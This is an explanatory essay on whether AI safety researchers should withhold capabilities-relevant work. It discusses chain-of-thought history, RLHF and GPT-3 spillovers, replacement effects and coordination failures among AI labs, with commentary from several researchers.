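Kulveit complained that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He thought the group might have grown and become better known if it had pursued its ideas about getting more out of language models. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

This account is one person's recollection from more than three years later. The group's silence probably delayed nothing, because other researchers had already published a paper on scratchpads in 2021 and the ReAct agent loop in 2022. Several people were independently building tools like AutoGPT, and Kulveit himself described harnesses as obvious.

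It is also hard to tell how much withholding research hurt the group's funding. The Long-Term Future Fund was leaving good projects unfunded in 2023, so a group that published more might have struggled too. Another commenter found records of about $2 million in donations to Kulveit's group over the years. Kulveit replied that the funding trouble had lasted from 2023 to 2025, and that funding had since increased.

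Another reader thought the choice should be easy, because nobody should want money for bringing their own death closer. Kulveit replied that most people can't keep turning down money and status in a healthy way. They usually gradually come to believe that the well-paid work is harmless or even helpful, and rarely decide to do harm for pay. If he is right, a funder who wants researchers to hold back risky ideas should expect to pay some of them to do so, or the field will gradually lose its most careful people.

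Ngo thought that groups which give credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run. Giving that credit is difficult, because anyone can claim to have had a brilliant idea and kept quiet about it.

### Step-by-step prompting before it was famous

Ngo's example of restraint was Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies language models. Ngo wrote that Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. As he understood it, she didn't publicise it widely because she was worried about accelerating capabilities. The account is second-hand and cautiously worded, but the idea mattered because it was an early step towards reasoning models.

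Other people were openly discussing step-by-step prompting at the time. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists examples from as early as July 2020, when users of the forum 4chan had GPT-3 play fictional characters who worked through arithmetic problems. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell discussed prompts that made GPT-3 break a problem into steps. They warned that a model that gives its verdict too early will use the remaining steps to rationalise it. They suggested letting the model reason first and then inserting a phrase such as "Thus, the correct answer is", which is close to what Kojima and colleagues did the following year.

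Academic researchers were taking a different approach to the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the January 2022 paper that made the technique famous, traces the use of written reasoning steps for mathematics problems to 2017.

About 18 months passed between the first public examples and the famous paper. In that time, anyone who looked in the right places could find a better way of using GPT-3, but companies weren't yet training models around it. If that delayed reasoning models by even a few months, it was a longer delay than almost any grant decision could cause. But Janus's silence can explain very little of the delay, because others were posting examples in public. Most people hadn't noticed the technique or hadn't seen why it mattered, and models may have needed to improve before it was very useful.

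Janus might still have made some difference by staying quiet, because an enthusiastic essay by someone with many readers could have drawn companies' attention to the technique. Conjecture's secrecy policy guards against this kind of risk.

The long delay was also bad for safety. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the famous chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the one describing GPT-3, so a model that was already public turned out to be much more capable than people had thought. He takes this as a sign that it may be impossible to test a model's abilities reliably before release. Withholding such techniques makes that problem slightly worse, because evaluators can't use them either.

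### The costs of stepping back

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues most directly that such restraint does more harm than good. The essay accepts that governments might slow AI down by regulation, or that companies might agree to pause. It objects to individual withdrawal, in which people who worry about AI each decide to avoid work that could speed it up. Because they are only part of the field, their withdrawal can slow AI but can't stop it.

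The essay's first complaint is that researchers who avoid every topic with implications for capabilities may be left with topics that lead nowhere. Promising alignment research will usually have such implications, because knowing how to build an *aligned* general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence. MIRI tried to avoid this problem by keeping results secret so that its researchers could think about anything, but secrecy stops researchers from talking freely to one another, which is the essay's next complaint.

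*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that people who disagree about the difficulty of alignment often have different kinds of AI in mind, some much easier to align than others. They could discover this by describing in detail how they expect powerful AI to work. Many avoid doing so for fear of helping capabilities, which the author says "massively hampers the alignment discussion". Soares's proposal for closed interpretability research would hamper discussion in that field too.

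People who stay away from leading companies also develop less engineering skill, because they have less computing power, less practical knowledge and no access to the newest models. Paul Christiano had a similar worry about alignment researchers who avoid work like RLHF.

The essay also predicts that cautious people will lose influence. If they all refuse to work at leading AI companies, those companies will still exist, but fewer of their employees will care about the danger or read alignment research. There will also be fewer jobs for alignment researchers. Governments may then be harder to persuade, because they listen to famous AI scientists. The Center for AI Safety listed such scientists first among the signatories of its statement on AI risk, and the essay argues that they had this authority because they had advanced AI.

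Kulveit applied this argument to Daniel Kokotajlo, who became widely respected for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. Kulveit argued that someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have listened to them. Ngo agreed that there was some evidence for this, since Ben Hoffman criticised OpenAI from outside in 2017 and the wider community paid him little attention.

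But concerned people who join AI companies don't always make them more careful. Some of those at OpenAI helped scale up GPT-3 and build ChatGPT. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom the essay quotes, warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. Deciding whether to join an AI company is also different from the decision most safety funders face. Refusing to publish an interpretability result is far less likely to put a careless person in a position of power than refusing a job at OpenAI.

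The essay leaves readers to judge how much time withdrawal gains. It doesn't quantify the downsides either, so its claim that they far outweigh the benefit is a judgement. It may also exaggerate how widespread the fear is. It quotes Soares asking people to stop advancing AI capabilities, but he was addressing those who do so deliberately, and he explicitly excluded alignment researchers who do it as a regrettable side effect.

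### How fear can distort an estimate

In a reply to a critic, the essay's author suggested some psychological reasons for excessive caution. People fear making the danger worse more than they look forward to reducing it. They also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. And when every effect of a decision is uncertain and indirect, fear makes the bad effects seem more likely and the good ones less likely.

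The author compares two uncertain stories. In one, a worried scientist does well in capabilities research, becomes famous and persuades others to take the danger seriously. In the other, the scientist publishes a capabilities paper that helps somebody build powerful AI sooner. Both depend on a series of events that nobody can predict, but the author says frightened people dismiss the first as wishful thinking and accept the second as plausible.

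Even a small error in estimating the odds can reverse a decision to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper has a 10 percent chance of adding 20 researcher-years of safety progress, an average gain of 2. It also has a 1 percent chance of bringing powerful AI forward by 30 days, which would lose about 82 researcher-years at the rate in the earlier break-even example, an average loss of 0.8. Publishing is therefore worth about 1.2 researcher-years on average. A nervous author who halves the chance of the benefit and doubles the chance of the harm gets −0.6 and keeps the paper private. Nobody can measure the difference between a 1 percent and a 2 percent chance of such an event, so the author may never discover the mistake.

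An ambitious researcher can make the opposite mistake just as easily, and Ngo's history of AI companies suggests that many did.

### Byrnes's case-by-case approach

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought the essay was right about many of the costs but wrong about what to do. Its author wanted people to stop worrying about timelines and ask only how to reduce the danger from AI. Byrnes replied that having more time is one way to reduce the danger. People who ignore timelines can't distinguish actions that do a great deal of good and shorten timelines negligibly from actions that shorten them a lot for almost no benefit.

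He would judge each case separately and keep reassessing it. Someone who joins OpenAI hoping to make it safer should check after a while what they are actually working on, whether they have argued for what they meant to, and whether colleagues are changing their mind in ways they wouldn't endorse. He refused to take sides on MIRI's secrecy because he didn't know what the secrets were.

Byrnes has a policy of not publishing insights about how intelligence works that would be important if true and that anyone building powerful AI would be bound to discover eventually. He may go on thinking about such an insight privately, and once somebody else has published it, he can talk openly about the alignment research that depends on it. He considers this a clear win.

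By this reasoning, if others are two years from finding the insight, publishing now would let everyone use it two years sooner. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so most of the extra use would probably go toward making AI more capable. If Byrnes keeps quiet, he alone can use the insight during those two years, and the field loses only what other alignment researchers would have done with it.

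That loss could be large if the alignment work takes a long time and can't start without the idea. Soares thinks some problems need many years of uninterrupted thought, and if he is right, the field might not have time for a two-year wait. The policy also requires Byrnes to recognise which ideas others are bound to find, and a researcher who overestimates his own ideas will keep too many of them private. Byrnes admits that deciding case by case is stressful and that he never knows whether he has got it right, but he still thinks it is far better than a general rule.

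### Evidence that caution was excessive

MIRI's old research would be a good place to look for evidence. MIRI stopped relying on it in 2020 and later began campaigning for a halt to the development of powerful AI, so it has no research lead to protect. It could let a few trusted outsiders read the work from 2017 to 2020 and compare it with what others have published since. If they found nothing that would have helped a company, or only ideas that others published within a few months, the secrecy achieved little. If they found a powerful method that companies still lack, MIRI was right to hide it.

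Researchers could also start recording the ideas they withhold. One of Ngo's readers suggested publishing a hash of each idea, which is a short code computed from the text describing it. The hash reveals nothing useful about a detailed text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it produces the same code. When somebody else publishes the idea, the researcher can reveal the original note and prove when they had it. After a few dozen cases, people would know how long withheld ideas usually stay undiscovered. If the typical gap was three months, withholding an idea would rarely be worth much trouble.

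Another commenter had considered doing this but decided against it, because showing that you had a *good* version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments. A third guessed that having an idea is only a small part of the work behind a capabilities advance. A list of withheld ideas would therefore exaggerate both the danger researchers had avoided and the credit they deserved.

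The losses from caution are even harder to record. When a result spills over, there is usually evidence of it, such as Fu and colleagues' citation of the work on induction heads. Nobody cites an experiment that a researcher dropped, or a conversation that two teams never had. Alignment researchers could list the projects they gave up, but there would be no reliable way to tell which would have worked. If Soares was right that people shy away from dangerous ideas before fully forming them, the list would also omit ideas that the researchers themselves don't know they missed.

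Funders can review the applications they rejected and find out what became of the applicants, but they have no record of the researcher who never applied because a friend said the project might shorten timelines.

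## Whether others would have done the work anyway

Keeping an idea private delays it only until somebody else has it. The benefit of restraint therefore depends on how close others are to the same idea and whether they would hold back too.

### How replacement limits a delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team can publish a new training technique in January, and that a rival working independently will publish it in July. If the team abstains, the world gets the technique six months later, so abstaining buys at most six months. It buys less if something else, such as computing power, is holding up the next model. If that model needs both the technique and a new data centre, then:

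delay = later of (July, data centre opens) − later of (January, data centre opens)

If the data centre is already open in January, the model arrives six months later than it otherwise would have. If it opens in April, the delay is three months. If it opens in October, there is no delay, because everyone has the technique by then.

The six-month limit assumes that the rival had no help from the team. A rival that got the idea from the team's earlier papers, or hired one of its members, would have finished later if the team had never started.

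If others would have done the work anyway, its benefits should be discounted as well as its harms. In the comments on *What just happened?*, one reader complained of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the good effects of their work and assume that the bad ones would have happened anyway. Another commenter, Raemon, argued that companies will fix the safety problems customers notice once those problems become a nuisance. Fixing them early brings the whole sequence of events forward. People then have about the same amount of time afterwards to learn from it, but researchers have less time beforehand to work on problems that no customer would pay to solve. Raemon's default guess was that commercially useful safety work is worse than useless.

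One reply was that a problem can be obvious enough that companies work on it, but not so obvious that the world stops AI development until it is solved. Doing the work early still helps if companies would fix such problems only partly or too late.

### The cases compared

In this table, "measured" entries come from an experiment or the historical record, "estimated" entries are somebody's judgement, and "disputed" entries are ones that informed people disagree about. The delays are to the technique or product, and the delay to powerful AI would usually be shorter.

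| Case | Route of spillover | Delay if safety researchers had abstained | Safety benefit | Who else was working on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Made language models more useful to customers (measured) | Anything from very little to more than two years (disputed) | A working method to study and build on (disputed) | Academics, on smaller systems; on large language models, mostly other alignment researchers (measured) |
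| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Showed how much larger models could do (measured) | At most two to four years (disputed) | Models strong enough for alignment experiments (disputed) | Several large labs had the means, but few were trying (disputed) |
| Induction heads and H3 | Suggested tests of recall for a rival architecture (measured) | Little (estimated) | An explanation of in-context learning in small models (measured) | Researchers on state space models and on recall (measured) |
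| Process supervision and o1 | Gave OpenAI's staff data and practice (estimated) | Probably months at most (estimated) | Reasoning that people can endorse, with no test of whether models became safer (disputed) | Researchers on prompting; DeepSeek later managed without it (measured) |
| Evaluators' agent scaffolds | Better software around models (estimated) | Almost none for METR's scaffolds in 2026 (measured) | Tests less likely to miss dangerous abilities (measured) | Academics, hobbyists and AI companies (measured) |
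| Published tests of agents | Gave developers targets (estimated) | Small, if developers had similar targets anyway (disputed) | Government institutes used two of them before model releases (measured) | Academics and AI companies (estimated) |
| Step-by-step prompting, which some safety researchers kept quiet about | None from those researchers | Almost none (estimated) | Slightly negative, since evaluators lacked the technique too (estimated) | Forum users and academics, in public from 2020 (measured) |

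The delay column matters most to a funder, but it has the least evidence. Only the entry for METR's scaffolds is measured, because METR could run its own software and the companies' software on the same tasks. A similar comparison is impossible for RLHF because nobody can observe what would have happened from 2017 onward without it.

The delays look largest for RLHF and GPT-3, where few others were trying. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* says that many alignment researchers shared the early belief that RLHF was impractical. That belief makes it less likely that others would have soon done the work instead, at least in the first years, because people don't usually hurry to do something they expect to fail.

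### GPT-3 and deliberate scaling

Christiano thought GPT-3 had done more to speed up AI than RLHF, which was alignment research with a commercial side effect. GPT-3 was a deliberate advance in capabilities, though some of the people behind it had safety motives. In his view, the field had long put too much effort into clever ideas and too little money into making networks bigger. He wrote that if people who cared about safety had accelerated AI, they had done so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner than others would have, especially by training GPT-3.

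According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei drove the scaling from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it meaningfully. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

Geoffrey Irving's reason was more practical. His team was struggling to get language models to obey instructions, and he told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that they then thought, "let's just make the language models stronger." Mallaby names Christiano as another supporter of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

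Irving's account shows how alignment experiments can create demand for larger models. But a funder can pay for an experiment without paying for a bigger model to run it on. Someone scaling up GPT-3 is working on capabilities directly, whatever their motives, so the estimate of under 1 percent for ordinary safety work doesn't apply to them.

It is hard to tell how much later something like GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared. Hao thinks the race could only have started at OpenAI, with its billionaire founders and Sam Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks this goes too far, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and somebody else would eventually have trained a large language model. One of his readers estimated that the whole AI safety community sped up progress by at most 24 to 48 months, because other organisations had been scaling up since about 2012. Another pointed out that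 Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many academics would have carried on, but more slowly and with less focus.

These estimates are guesses too, but they are far larger than the guesses about side effects. Christiano thinks his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and Habryka's figures imply four to eight weeks for RLHF. If deliberate scaling brought it forward by even six months, that is more than three times the eight-week figure. A funder worried about timelines would therefore learn more from asking whether an applicant plans to build a stronger model than from looking for side effects.

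Amodei's team also wrote the paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academics that human-level AI was plausible, and he at first criticised Amodei for being unwilling to withhold it. He withdrew the criticism after readers told him that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing them. OpenAI could use the results itself during that time, so the secrecy probably slowed its competitors more than it slowed progress on the most advanced models.

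### When "someone else" is a colleague

OpenAI's researchers also influenced what its rivals did. DeepMind's leaders had expected human-level AI to come from agents that learn in virtual worlds, and paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance at DeepMind". Irving couldn't say so openly, but he knew OpenAI already had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He argued that language contains enough human knowledge for a model to learn from it without a body. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

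If someone at OpenAI in 2020 believed that DeepMind would build large language models anyway, they would have been right, but partly because a former colleague had moved to DeepMind and argued for building them.

Ngo thinks this was part of a pattern. In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had assistants trained with human feedback, and alignment researchers had helped build all of them. He doesn't clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but he expects they reasoned that someone else would do it if they didn't. The most likely candidates were the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic, whose members also cared about alignment and, according to Ngo, justified their own work the same way. He calls this "a colossal coordination failure".

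Anthropic held its own assistant back until after ChatGPT came out, which is some evidence that a rival would have waited. OpenAI couldn't be sure of that at the time, but it could have asked Anthropic.

In the first instalment of *What just happened?*, Ngo calls the general mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone thinks an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and becomes one of the main people bringing it about.

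He thinks this mistake is easy to make when reasoning about marginal effects, because nobody can check what a rival would have done. The reasoning can also be circular. In one of his deliberately simplified examples, people trust that Amodei cares about alignment because he scaled up GPT-2. They think this was good for alignment because it gave OpenAI a bigger lead over China, and that the lead was good because OpenAI cares about alignment. Their evidence that OpenAI cares is that it employs people like Amodei.

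The problem can be harder to see when the justification has several steps. Ngo distinguishes research on the hard parts of alignment from work meant to make that research possible, and from work meant to support *that* work. RLHF was supposed to lead to better methods of oversight, and larger models were supposed to help with RLHF. If each step has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, scaling has only a 25 percent chance of producing the intended oversight research, while its effect on capabilities is immediate.

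Ngo adds that alignment researchers, himself included, were reluctant to accuse powerful people of bad faith, so weak arguments went unchallenged. He once strongly downvoted a post criticising AI companies, and thinks he did so because he was afraid it would alienate OpenAI.

### Three groups and a lost year

Each group can be right about its own effect while the groups together do a great deal of harm. Suppose groups A, B and C can each release the same kind of system in January, and the fastest developer outside these groups will be ready the following January.

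Developer A considers waiting but concludes that this would change nothing, because B and C will release their systems anyway. B and C reason the same way. All three release in January, and each estimates that its own release did no harm. If all three had waited, such a system would have arrived a year later.

If the system also brings powerful AI forward by a year, the loss is 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, at the rate used in the earlier break-even example. Dividing the blame equally among the three groups would make each responsible for four months. If each group instead blamed itself for the full year, they would be counting the same year three times.

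A's expected gain from waiting depends on how likely B and C are to wait. If each has a 10 percent chance of waiting, independently of the other, there is a 1 percent chance that both do, and A gains about four days on average by waiting. If each has a 50 percent chance, A gains three months, and at 90 percent it gains nearly ten. A has to talk to B and C to find out which of these is closest, because it can't work that out by thinking harder about its own research.

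The result also depends on when the outside developer would be ready. If that would be in March, even perfect cooperation delays the new system by only two months. And while the groups wait, safety researchers can't study it.

### Choosing for a wider group

As a remedy, Ngo proposes that people decide as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. One of his reasons is that people copy each other, especially those they trust, so a respected researcher who joins an AI company makes it more acceptable for others to join. He also thinks that people with similar views tend to make similar decisions even if they never speak, and that underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it.

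Someone who followed this advice would be less willing to join a company they consider unethical in order to limit its harm, or to race because they think they are the good guys. They would also prefer research that rewards deep study over research that seems helpful only in small amounts. Ngo admits that the rule is blunt and people in unusual positions will have to use their judgement.

For more complicated decisions, Ngo wants people to publicly state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. He then wants them to either admit when events have proved them wrong or say that their reasons have changed. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began to advance them. Ngo prefers statements from individuals because no particular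 person is responsible for a promise made by a group.

This would help funders as well. Suppose an applicant writes that a project is harmless because companies will publish the same method within six months. The funder can check six months later, and after twenty such grants it would know how often these predictions come true. The check isn't perfect, because a company may have published the method only after seeing the grantee's work, but it is better than not checking.

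### Responses from those involved

Irving came closest to answering Ngo when he explained why he moved to the UK's AI Security Institute. He wrote that technical safety work at companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thinks the arguments for doing it are right in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

A commenter who appears to be Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher whom Ngo praises, agreed with much of the history but didn't recognise his own reasoning in it. The safety rationale for WebGPT was that looking things up would make a model more honest, and he remembered telling people at OpenAI that this rationale was obviously bad. He had also pushed hard for EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting. He now doubts that this made any difference and isn't sure he would do it again.

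In response to the first instalment of *What just happened?*, Wei Dai thought Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people in general are at strategy. He pointed out that MIRI, which Ngo treats more kindly than the AI companies, had itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan began with theory and so did little damage when it failed. That is an advantage over a plan that begins by training a bigger model.

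Samuel Marks of Anthropic accepts that he has followed much the same policy as Christiano and would change it if it had made things worse, but he isn't convinced it did. He thinks current models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't, and that they could easily have been harder to monitor and less useful for safety research. As a different test of motives, he suggests asking whether a researcher would be happy for every AI company to have their results. If so, they probably aren't working mainly to help their own company win. Marks concedes that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his results are commercially valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing them.

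Ngo replied that he can't show whether the policy did more harm than good, because that would require judging counterfactuals, which he thinks nobody can do reliably. His history gives good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own effect, but it doesn't establish how large the harm was, or even that there was harm overall. Another participant objected that anyone who wants to discredit a whole approach should first work out how much damage it did.

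Ngo also proposed that the community treat arguments from hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. The same participant feared that this would rule out too many good projects. It would also count against people who want to withhold money, because their claim that refusing a grant will delay powerful AI is a hard-to-check counterfactual too.

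### Developers outside the group

An agreement among some developers to hold back doesn't bind the others. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, gives examples of how close those outside such a group have been. On a general index of AI capabilities, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. DeepSeek's success came between these two events. According to the reply, by 2025 a pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had to include Meta and xAI, or else limit how far the signatories' models could get ahead of everyone else's.

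This is a strong reason to doubt that the same kind of agreement would gain a year today, but it is a weaker defence of what people did before 2022. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek entered a race that GPT-3 and ChatGPT had already started, and copying a successful method is much easier than trying an unproven one. How close they were to the leaders in 2024 doesn't show how far they would have got if nobody had gone first.

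The essay also gives reasons to doubt that safety-minded employees could have enforced an agreement. It lists six struggles inside OpenAI, from Musk's departure to the attempt to make the company fully for-profit, and counts two as victories for safety. If winning such a fight takes half the staff and only 5 percent are on your side, recruiting makes more sense than making demands. The essay suggests pledges that take effect only once enough people have signed. In the three-group example, such a pledge would remove A's main reason for not waiting, because A would never be the only one waiting.

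Company policies can make such agreements harder. The essay quotes a provision in Google DeepMind's safety framework under which the added risk from releasing a model is probably low if other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Each release may well meet that condition, but if every company had a similar rule, the least careful one would lower the standard for all the others.

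### Overstating the group's influence

People can also go wrong by reasoning as if they were deciding for a whole group. A researcher who imagines deciding for a thousand colleagues may be deciding for only three, and will then give up useful work without causing the delay they expected. One of Ngo's critics thought that people's decisions are much less closely linked than Ngo supposes, and that ordinary reasoning about one's own effects is usually good enough.

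The rule can also favour the opposite choice. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that if everyone worried about AI had refused to work on capabilities fifteen years ago, other companies would still have built AI, but their leaders wouldn't have warned the public about it. Another reader pointed out that this follows Ngo's own advice to consider what would happen if the whole group made the same choice. People can therefore accept that advice and still disagree about which choice is better.

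It is also unclear where restraint should end. In the discussion of the first instalment of *What just happened?*, one reader asked whether people should refuse to use ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype, hoping to burst an investment bubble. The reader thought not, but wanted a principle for drawing the line. Someone replied that a five-year-old could answer most of these questions: tell the truth, and don't build the dangerous thing. Simple rules like these are harder to bend once a community has adopted them, but people can also rationalise their choice of rules. Those who value integrity still disagree about whether it forbids advancing capabilities at all.
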